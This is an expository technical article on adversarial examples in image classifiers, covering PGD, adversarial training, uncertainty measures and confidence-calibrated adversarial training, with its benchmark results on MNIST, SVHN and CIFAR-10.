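# Training with uncertainty to resist adversarial examples: confidence-calibrated, stochastic and Bayesian methods

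## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and measures of uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to fool a neural network that classifies images. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates such inputs during training and teaches the network their correct labels. A smaller family of methods works with the network's uncertainty. Some train the network to give low-confidence answers on altered inputs, so that the user can reject them. Others soften the training labels, add random noise inside the network, or replace its single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights.

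### What the attacker may change

The usual illustration of an adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues computed a faint pattern from the gradients of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and added it to the photograph. The photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now classified it as a gibbon. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint the two pictures.

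Suppose a classifier f correctly assigns an image x to its class y, so that f(x) = y. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) defines an adversarial example as x + δ, where δ is a small perturbation and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Four measures of a perturbation's size are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. A threat model usually fixes one of these norms and a maximum size ε. The most common benchmark in this literature uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each of the 3,072 colour values in an image can therefore change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

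The standard L∞ and L2 limits for CIFAR-10, 8/255 and 0.5, allow different sets of perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit, but the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. A change of 0.5 to a single value is within the L2 limit but about sixteen times the L∞ limit. Since neither set contains the other, a network that resists every perturbation in one may still fail on some in the other.

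### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has done the worst that the threat model permits:

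min over θ of 𝔼 [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, is a quick way to approximate the inner maximisation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces this single step with many short ones. For an L∞ limit, PGD works as follows.

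1. Start from a random perturbation δ inside the limit.
2. Run the network on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here, so all values move by the same amount.
4. Project back: cut off any change that exceeds ε, and any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
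5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. An evaluator will often restart from several random points and keep the most damaging result.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained with ten attack steps of 2/255 inside a limit of 8/255, which is common practice. If a pixel value starts 3 brightness levels above its original and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 5, 7 and then 9 levels above, and the projection cuts the 9 back to 8, where it stays. They estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one, because of the extra passes through the network.

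PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss, so a low adversarial loss does not prove that the loss is low for every permitted perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found evidence that PGD comes close. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods seldom reach.

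TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image and on its perturbed version. A larger weight β on the penalty favors consistency under attack over accuracy on clean images.

Adversarial training has survived years of attempts to break it, but one of its two well-known shortcomings is that the robustness fades outside the threat model used in training. Stutz and colleagues observe that adversarial examples often turn up just beyond the ε-ball on which the network trained, and that training against L∞ perturbations does not protect against perturbations in other norms. They suspect that the training target is to blame, which is plausible. Adversarial training requires the network to give a confident, correct answer everywhere inside the ball, and there is no sensible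 way to extend a confident answer to arbitrary regions outside it.

The other shortcoming is a loss of accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared published robust models with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. For CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images. Part of the reason may be that a ball around one image can contain images of another class, which makes the training objective contradictory. Both problems motivated confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), in which Stutz and colleagues train the network to be less confident as the perturbation grows and reject inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold.

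### Confidence, entropy and calibration

A classifier's last layer produces one score z(k) for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all classes j

The confidence is the largest of these numbers. It ignores how the remainder is spread, which the entropy takes into account:

H(p) = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

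With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and for ten classes it reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when each has 0.1. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. If two classes have 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, while if one class has 0.5 and nine others share the rest equally, it is about 2.58 bits. The confidence is 0.5 in both cases, so rejecting inputs by confidence can give different results from rejecting them by entropy.

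The softmax formula does not guarantee that a network's confidence is a reliable probability. For that, the network must be calibrated, meaning that it correctly classifies a fraction c of the inputs to which it assigns confidence c. For example, 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The expected calibration error measures how far a network is from being calibrated. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

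Calibration is measured as an average over a distribution of inputs, and an attacker changes that distribution. On handwritten digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a simple softmax classifier was wrong 99.9% of the time at an average confidence of 79.3%. A calibrated classifier with that confidence would have been wrong about 21% of the time. A stronger classifier, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits at an average confidence of 97.6%.

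A selective classifier, which may reject inputs, needs to rank its wrong answers as more uncertain than its right ones, and calibration does not guarantee this. A network that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding what to reject. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that several adversarial training methods improved robust accuracy but made this ranking worse.

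### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network's prediction may be uncertain for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, such as an image so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data included nothing like the input, so that several equally good networks would give different answers.

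Separating them takes more than one model. Suppose there is a distribution q over the weights Θ, as in a Bayesian neural network, or simply a handful of networks with equal say. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, use the standard decomposition:

H( 𝔼[p(y | x, Θ)] ) = 𝔼[ H(p(y | x, Θ)) ] + I(Y; Θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the mutual information between the label and the weights, is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model is right. It represents epistemic uncertainty and is zero when all the models agree. An example with two models and two classes, cat and dog, illustrates these terms.

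| Model 1 (cat, dog) | Model 2 (cat, dog) | Average | Total uncertainty | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bit | 0.53 bit |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.47 bit | 0.47 bit | 0 |

The top two rows have the same averaged prediction, so only the decomposition distinguishes a blurred image from a disagreement between the models. In the bottom row, both models favour "dog". If the image shows a cat and an attacker has shifted both models' predictions in the same way, the mutual information is zero and the total uncertainty is low, just as they would be for an easy photograph of a dog. A single ordinary network has one set of weights, so its mutual information is always zero.

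### Why an attacked input need not look uncertain

The intuition behind using uncertainty as a defence is that adversarial examples lie away from the natural images on which the network trained, so a network with good uncertainty estimates should have low confidence in its predictions on them. But confidence is also an output of the network, so an attacker can use its gradients to search for inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

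Consider an image of a cat and a rule that rejects any answer with confidence below 0.5. Standard PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, which amounts to driving down the probability of "cat". It may well stop at cat 0.30, dog 0.36, deer 0.34. The label is wrong, and the rule catches it. An attacker who knows the rule changes the objective and looks for the perturbation that makes some wrong class as probable as possible:

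max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of p(k | x + δ)

If a permitted perturbation gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, this search may find it, and the rule will accept the perturbed input. Stutz and colleagues use this objective both to train CCAT and to test it. An attacker can target entropy or mutual information in the same way, by adding the score to the loss. A defence therefore has to show that confidence stays low on attacked inputs even when the attacker is trying to raise it. Early detectors did not manage this. Feng and colleagues report that a 2017 scheme that flagged adversarial examples by their uncertainty was defeated the same year, along with most other detectors of the time.

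An attack of this kind is adaptive, meaning that its designer knows the whole defence, including any rejection rule, and targets the defence's weakest part. It is normally also a white-box attack, with access to the network's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, and either searches by trial and error or builds perturbations on a substitute network and hopes they transfer to the target.

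### Gradient masking, AutoAttack and the current level

Because PGD follows gradients, a defence can defeat it by making the gradients useless while leaving the adversarial examples in place, which is called gradient masking. For example, if a network contains a rounding step, the gradient through that step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has nothing to follow. One symptom of gradient masking is that a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. This should not happen with a robust network, since a white-box attacker could always ignore the extra information and run the same black-box attack. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this symptom in networks trained on FGSM perturbations.

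Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, describes a recent case in his own classifier. It compares an image's features with class averages that depend on a hard choice of label. A tiny perturbation can flip that choice, so the gradient from one iteration of an attack is no longer valid at the next. He concluded that the apparent robustness of an early version, built entirely on such averages, was an artefact. He applied the usual remedies: replacing the discontinuous step with a smooth approximation, attacking a similar network without the step and transferring the result, and running a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

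AutoAttack combines several of these precautions in a fixed set of four attacks, including a black-box random search and versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The public leaderboard RobustBench scores defences with AutoAttack, and two defences published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 have a robust accuracy below 0.3% on CIFAR-10 test images at L∞ 8/255.

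Passing AutoAttack does not prove that a model is robust either. One network on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once evaluators added perturbations transferred from the model it was based on. Croce and colleagues, who presented the leaderboard in *RobustBench* (2021), therefore invite adaptive evaluations from outside researchers. The standard AutoAttack score also counts a wrong label at any confidence, so for methods that reject inputs, it does not test whether an attacker could also have got past the rejection rule.

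As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 was 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the model with 300 million synthetic images. An ordinarily trained network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Higher reported figures should be interpreted cautiously. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%, but that is its AutoAttack score, and an adaptive attack reduced it to 73.10%. Wang claims 76.4% under his own attack protocol for his classifier on top of the Bartoldson network. The unmodified network scored 74.1% under that protocol, so the gain he reports is 2.3 points.

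Older leaderboard entries are lower, with Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, TRADES at 53.08% and the best entry from 2020 at 65.87%. A defence that reached 55% was a strong result in 2019 and would be almost twenty points behind now, though much of the difference comes from larger networks and synthetic training data. The natural ceiling is also below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that scaling up current methods would level off near 90%. In a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like their original class to people either.

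## How confidence-calibrated adversarial training works

In CCAT, the training target for an image depends on the size of the adversarial perturbation. A clean image keeps its correct label with full confidence. As the perturbation grows, the target shifts towards the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and it becomes exactly uniform at the edge of the ε-ball.

### One training step

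For a problem with K classes, Stutz and colleagues repeat the following steps until training ends.

1. Draw a random batch of labelled images and split it into two halves.
2. For each image x with label y in the first half, search for the perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, that makes some wrong class as probable as possible.
3. Compute a weight from the size of that perturbation: λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.
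4. Build the target for x + δ by giving every class (1 − λ)/K and adding λ to the true class.
5. Update the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between its outputs and the targets. The perturbed images have the targets from step 4, and the second half of the batch, which stays clean, has its ordinary labels.

CCAT differs only in steps 2 to 4 from a version of adversarial training that also attacks half of each batch. The clean half is optional in that version, and Mądry and colleagues attack every image, but CCAT needs it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele point out in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, the 2019 preprint of the same work, that training on attacked images alone would not work, because the loss would then not train the network to predict correct labels.

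A single update shows how CCAT differs from adversarial training. Suppose an attack has moved an image of a cat by the full ε, and the network now gives "dog" 0.95, "cat" 0.04 and the other eight classes 0.01 between them. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the target. In adversarial training the target is 1 for "cat" and 0 for the rest, so the update lowers the "dog" score with a strength of 0.95 and raises the "cat" score with a strength of 0.96. In CCAT every class has a target of 0.1, so the update lowers the "dog" score with a strength of 0.85 but raises the "cat" score with a strength of only 0.06, less than the roughly 0.10 for each of the eight unrelated classes. CCAT therefore trains the network to give "dog" a lower probability on the perturbed image, without training it to recognise the cat.

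The rejection rule is therefore essential. Stutz and colleagues used 1,000 held-out clean images to set the confidence threshold so that at least 99% of the correctly classified ones pass. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6.

### The attack used in training

The search in step 2 uses the confidence-maximising objective from the previous section. At every iteration, it recomputes which wrong class has the highest confidence, so one run covers every wrong class. If no permitted perturbation raises the confidence in any wrong class, the best choice is δ = 0, so the weight λ is 1 and the image keeps its ordinary label.

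Stutz and colleagues run this search for 40 iterations and add momentum and what they call backtracking to PGD. Momentum averages each gradient step with earlier ones. Backtracking uses an extra pass through the network to check whether each step raised the objective. If it did, the attack keeps the step. Otherwise it discards the step and divides the step size by 1.5. Some runs start from δ = 0 and others from a random perturbation whose size is uniform between 0 and ε. Each run returns the best perturbation from any iteration rather than the last one.

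Backtracking requires extra passes, so they count 40 iterations with it as equal to 60 without. Attacking half a batch this way takes about three times as much computation as attacking a whole batch with the common ten-step PGD.

### The target and the choice of ρ

The exponent ρ controls how quickly the target becomes uniform. The table below shows the targets for ten classes with ε = 0.03 and ρ = 10, the value of ρ Stutz and colleagues use. The last column gives the true class's target with ρ = 1, where λ decreases linearly.

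| Size of perturbation | In brightness steps of 1/255 | λ | Target for true class | Target for each other class | True class if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 0.006 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.015 | 3.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

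With ρ = 10, the target for the true class drops steeply. It is already down to 0.32 at a distance of 1/255, or about 0.004, which is the smallest change an attacker can make to an ordinary image file because such files store brightness in whole steps. The network can still be confident on clean test images, although they all differ from the training images by far more than one step, because the loss lowers confidence only at the points that the attack finds, not at every point at the same distance. Natural variation between images evidently rarely leads to such points.

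In their supplement, Stutz and colleagues compare seven values of ρ. They attack each network with the confidence-maximising search, now with 1,000 iterations, and report robust error with and without rejection. With rejection, they count errors only among inputs that pass the threshold. For comparison, they include adversarial training on batches in which half the examples are clean, once with its usual attack and once with CCAT's.

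| Training | SVHN, with rejection | SVHN, without | CIFAR-10, with rejection | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.9% | 56.9% | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| Adversarial training, CCAT's attack | 52.5% | 58.7% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| CCAT, ρ = 1 | 43.0% | 82.4% | 72.4% | 95.3% |
| CCAT, ρ = 2 | 44.2% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 95.1% |
| CCAT, ρ = 4 | 35.8% | 80.4% | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| CCAT, ρ = 6 | 32.8% | 72.1% | 69.8% | 94.1% |
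| CCAT, ρ = 8 | 42.3% | 84.6% | 65.3% | 93.2% |
| CCAT, ρ = 10 | 38.5% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 95.0% |
| CCAT, ρ = 12 | 36.3% | 81.8% | 63.0% | 96.6% |

The second row separates the effect of CCAT's attack from that of its target. Changing only the attack changes robust error with rejection by less than three points on either dataset, so the large difference on SVHN must come from the target. The columns without rejection show that CCAT offers little protection unless the user rejects inputs, since an attacker can change the label of nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

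Stutz and colleagues conclude that a higher ρ usually gives better robustness, and on CIFAR-10 the error falls from 72.4% to 63.0% as ρ increases. The pattern is much less clear on SVHN, where the error is lowest at ρ = 6, almost ten points higher at ρ = 8, and then falls again. They tested on 1,000 images, so gaps of two or three points can easily be due to chance. Clean error hardly depends on ρ. On CIFAR-10 without rejection, it stays between 9.2% and 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training.

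They chose ρ = 10 for both datasets because it generalised better to unseen attacks, although ρ = 6 and ρ = 12 gave better results on SVHN. These attacks were therefore unseen in training but influenced the choice of ρ, which makes them a slightly weaker test of generalisation.

The preprint gives a second formula for the weight, λ = exp(−ρ‖δ‖∞), which never reaches zero. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual limit is ε = 0.3. With ρ = 7, λ is still 0.12 at that limit, so the true class has a target probability of 0.21. Because the formula does not depend on ε, the same ρ would give the true class a target of 0.83 at a limit of ε = 0.03. The power formula in step 3 scales with ε, so its target is always the uniform distribution at the limit.

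In the preprint, Stutz and colleagues found that the exponential formula did better on MNIST against the attack seen in training. Its robust error after rejection was 7.7%, compared with 21.9% for the power formula. They suspected that the remaining bias towards the true label helped. The power formula did better against unseen attacks, with an error of 29.0% compared with 40.0% when they raised the perturbation limit to 0.4, and 1.6% compared with 14.7% for perturbations in the L1 norm.

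The final paper keeps only the power formula, yet its robust error for the seen attack on MNIST is 7.4%. By then, Stutz and colleagues had also cut the step size of the training attack from 0.05 to 0.005 and halved the number of iterations in the test attack. They had also made robust error stricter by counting clean images that the network misclassifies and rejects, if an attacker can raise its confidence in the wrong answer above the threshold. The stricter definition can only raise the error, so the improvement most likely comes from the better training attack, though the weaker test attack may have contributed.

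### Extrapolation beyond the ball

The training loss constrains the network's output only on clean images and on perturbed images inside their ε-balls. Whether the low confidence continues outside the balls therefore depends on how the network generalises. Stutz and colleagues expect it to continue, for two reasons.

Low confidence can be expected to extend beyond the ball used in training for two reasons. First, the uniform distribution is a reasonable answer almost anywhere. If an image of a 2 gradually turns into an image of a 7, a confident "2" becomes wrong at some point, but there is no natural place to switch to a confident "7". A uniform answer is acceptable wherever the image shows no clear digit. Second, the transition to the uniform distribution is steep. With ρ = 10, the target is practically constant from the middle of the ball outwards. A network that fits this target has a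 flat output at the boundary, and the loss does not push its confidence up again until the input is close to another training image.

Both reasons are plausible, but they depend on how trained networks tend to behave, and Stutz and colleagues do not prove that a network will behave this way. Their direct evidence is a set of plots for individual images. In the preprint, they average the pixels of a handwritten 2 and a 7. The adversarially trained network classifies the blend as an 8 with confidence 0.995, while CCAT's output is almost exactly uniform, with a highest probability of 0.11. The contrast is smaller for a blend of a 2 and a 4, where the highest probability is 0.40 for adversarial training and 0.12 for CCAT. They also follow each network's output along adversarial directions for the first ten SVHN test images. The adversarially trained network often changes to a confident wrong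 answer just outside the ball, while the CCAT network mostly stays close to uniform, with a few exceptions.

A few lines through a 3,072-dimensional space are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because an attacker can choose any direction and needs only one where the hypothesis fails. Results for attacks in other norms mostly support it, but on CIFAR-10 the robust error after rejection rises to 92.4% when the attacker is allowed twice the ε used in training.

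The flat output also raises the risk of gradient masking. Its gradient is close to zero, so a failed attack on a CCAT network is weak evidence that no confident adversarial example is nearby.

### Confidence far from the training data

The idea of training a network to be unsure away from its data precedes CCAT. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the data. Hein also co-wrote the CCAT paper.

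The result concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The next step in the proof is to follow a ray from the origin.

1. Take an input x and move to αx for larger and larger α. Since there are only finitely many regions and all are convex, the ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
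2. In that region, each class score grows or shrinks linearly with α.
3. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear part, one class has the steepest slope for almost every x, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax function turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

With two classes and a lead of 0.1α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100. Neither a rejection threshold nor dividing all scores by a constant helps against such inputs, since the lead still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, by contrast, make nearly uniform predictions far from the data, because their scores are sums of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training points.

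The ResNet-20 networks that Stutz and colleagues train are ReLU networks, so the theorem limits what CCAT can achieve. The uniform output cannot extend indefinitely unless the linear parts of two classes coincide exactly, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. At best, it can cover the inputs that matter in practice. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so images form a bounded set and the theorem does not directly apply to them.

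For such bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues change the training instead. Half of each batch consists of noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing them at random, and then smoothing the result. The simpler version of their method penalises high confidence on the noise images themselves. They found that this leaves confident predictions close by, so the second version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), penalises the highest confidence in a whole ball around each noise image z:

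max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k of log p(k | u)

The maximum is approximated with 40 steps of PGD, with ε set to 0.3. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists ACET, used with a confidence threshold at test time, among the methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data.

ACET and CCAT both search a ball for the most confident prediction and then train the network to be less confident there. In ACET the centre of the ball is noise with no correct class, so the search includes all classes and confidence should be low everywhere in the ball. In CCAT the centre is a training image, so the search has to leave out the true class, and λ has to change the target from the full label at the centre to uniform at the edge. Hein and colleagues report that ACET sometimes also lowers confidence on adversarial examples, although it does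 not train on them.

### Proposition 1: two points at distance ε

Stutz and colleagues prove one theoretical result about CCAT, for a problem with only two possible inputs. The input x = 0 occurs with probability p0 and always belongs to class 2, while x = ε occurs with probability 1 − p0 and always belongs to class 1. A classifier that memorises the two labels makes no errors. But each point is a permitted perturbation of the other, so adversarial training trains the classifier to assign both labels to each point.

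Let a be the score of class 1 minus the score of class 2 at x = 0, and let b be the same difference at x = ε. The classifier is right on both points if a is negative and b is positive. For adversarial training, the attacker picks whichever point is worse for the true label, and the expected loss is

L(a, b) = p0 · log(1 + exp(max(a, b))) + (1 − p0) · log(1 + exp(−min(a, b)))

The first term falls when the larger of a and b falls, and the second term falls when the smaller one rises. The loss is lowest when a and b are equal, so the classifier gives the same answer at both points. The best common value is log((1 − p0)/p0), where the classifier's probabilities equal the frequencies of the two classes. The classifier then always predicts the more common class, and its error is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p0. The solution is the same when half of each batch is clean.

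With p0 = 0.3, an adversarially trained classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 at both points. It therefore misclassifies x = 0, which occurs 30% of the time.

In CCAT, the attack still moves each point onto the other, but at distance ε the power formula gives λ = 0, so the target for a moved point is 0.5 for each class. At x = ε, clean examples of class 1 have weight 0.7 and moved examples have weight 0.3, so the best probability for class 1 is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. At x = 0, the same calculation gives class 2 a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Both predictions are correct, so the error is zero. In general, Stutz and colleagues show that CCAT makes no errors on this problem if λ(ε) is below both p0/(1 − p0) and (1 − p0)/p0, which for p0 = 0.3 means below 3/7. The power formula always meets this condition, but the exponential formula with ρ = 7 and ε = 0.3 fails it when the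 rarer class has a probability below about 0.11.

The proposition covers only the error on clean inputs, although Stutz and colleagues describe this as CCAT achieving both robustness and accuracy. If an attacker moves x = 0 to x = ε, the CCAT classifier predicts class 1 with confidence 0.85, higher than its confidence of 0.65 on the clean input. Any confidence threshold that accepts x = 0 therefore also accepts the attacked version. Without rejection, an attacker can make the CCAT classifier err on every input, whereas the adversarially trained classifier, which always predicts the same class, has a robust error of 30%. No classifier without a reject option could have a lower robust error, because the ball around each point contains both points.

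It is also unclear how far the toy case explains the accuracy that adversarial training loses on images. It assumes that images of different classes lie within ε of each other, and Stutz and colleagues say only that larger balls might contain such images. In the preprint, they extend the idea to balls that merely overlap, where CCAT's targets are close to uniform in most of both balls and the conflict largely disappears. The proof also assumes that the classifier can take any value at each point, that the attack finds the exact maximum and that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, none of which holds for a deep network on CIFAR-10. Both possible inputs are in the training data, so the proposition does not cover extrapolation, which CCAT's defence against unseen attacks depends on.

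## What confidence-calibrated training achieved, and what stronger attacks found

CCAT works only if the network assigns low confidence to perturbed inputs absent from training, and the only way to check this is to attack it. In their own tests, Stutz and colleagues found that CCAT resisted several kinds of unseen attack far better than adversarial training. A stronger attack, published three years later, removed most of CCAT's robustness to large L∞ perturbations on SVHN and left it well behind ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. CCAT kept most of its robustness on MNIST.

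### Robust error with a reject option

Stutz and colleagues call their robust error with rejection the confidence-thresholded robust error. It counts only the wrong answers that the network accepts.

Each network has its own threshold τ, chosen so that the network rejects at most 1% of the held-out clean images it classifies correctly. On MNIST, the threshold is 0.85 for CCAT and rounds to 1.00 for adversarial training, because the adversarially trained network is almost certain about nearly every digit. The choice uses only clean images, so the threshold can't be tuned to a particular attack.

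Let c(x) be the network's confidence on an image x, and let x′ be the most damaging perturbed version of x that the attacks found. The error is then a ratio of two counts over the test images:

- the numerator counts images for which the network accepts a wrong answer, on x or on x′, meaning that c ≥ τ and the label is wrong
- the denominator counts images for which it accepts any answer, on x or on x′

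Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and accepts 89 of these. It misclassifies the other 10 and accepts 6 of them. An attacker then makes the network misclassify 30 of the 89 images and still accept them, and also raises the confidence above τ on 2 of the 4 misclassified images that the network had rejected. The numerator is 30 + 6 + 2 = 38, the denominator is 89 + 6 + 2 = 97, and the error is 39.2%. With τ = 0, the network accepts everything and the measure equals ordinary robust error.

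Stutz and colleagues avoid the area under the ROC curve, a common metric in the detection literature, because it summarises how well a score separates clean from adversarial inputs over all thresholds. These include thresholds that would make the network reject a large share of clean inputs, which they consider unusable in practice.

### The original tests

Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so a measured robust error is only a lower bound on the true error, and it depends on how thoroughly the evaluators searched. Stutz and colleagues searched more thoroughly than was usual at the time, running seven attacks on each of 1,000 test images for L∞ perturbations.

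| Attack | Method | Iterations | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-CE | Standard PGD, which lowers the probability of the true class | 200 | 50 |
| PGD-Conf | PGD that raises the confidence in a wrong class, with momentum and backtracking | 1,000 | 11 |
| Query Limited | The same search, with gradients estimated from the network's outputs | 1,000 | 11 |
| Simple | Black-box search that changes single pixels by ε | 1,000 | 10 |
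| Square | Black-box random search | 5,000 | 1 |
| Geometry | Black-box search without gradients | 1,000 | 1 |
| Random | Random perturbations within the limit | – | 5,000 samples |

All of these attacks except PGD-CE are designed to maximise confidence in a wrong class, so they target the rejection rule as well as the label. For each image, Stutz and colleagues kept the adversarial example with the highest confidence from any attack and any start, so one success is enough to count the image as an error.

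Training on SVHN and CIFAR-10 used only L∞ perturbations up to 0.03. The unseen attacks used L∞ perturbations up to 0.06 and L2, L1 and L0 perturbations up to 2, 24 and 10, respectively. They also included adversarial frames, which let the attacker repaint a border three pixels wide, about a third of a 32 × 32 image.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. The clean error is measured without rejection, and the other columns give confidence-thresholded robust errors. Half-and-half adversarial training is the closest comparison to CCAT because both use ResNet-20 and keep half of every batch clean.

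| Training | Clean | L∞ 0.03 (seen) | L∞ 0.06 | L2 | L1 | L0 | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 96.7 |
| Adversarial, half-and-half | 16.6 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 |
| Adversarial, full batch | 19.4 | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 72.3 | 79.6 |
| CCAT | 10.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| TRADES | 15.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 | 36.9 | 72.1 |
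| MSD | 18.4 | 53.2 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 68.6 | 39.2 | 82.6 |

CCAT loses much less clean accuracy than adversarial training, but it is somewhat worse against the attack it trained on, with an error of 68.4% compared with 62.7%. The difference is larger for images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. The false positive rate, which measures how often an attacker can turn such images into accepted errors, is 59.9% for CCAT and 47.6% for half-and-half adversarial training. CCAT offsets part of this difference with fewer mistakes on clean images.

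TRADES has a much lower error, 43.5%, on the attack seen during training. The comparison is not quite fair, since the TRADES network has 46.1 million weights and the CCAT network has 4.3 million. TRADES also trains on perturbed versions of every image in a batch.

The gains appear in the other norms. Against L2 perturbations, CCAT's error is 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for adversarial training. CCAT also beats MSD, which trains on L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations together, although CCAT trains only on L∞ ones. However, MSD trained with smaller L2 and L1 limits than the test used, so it had not seen L2 and L1 perturbations as large as the test allowed.

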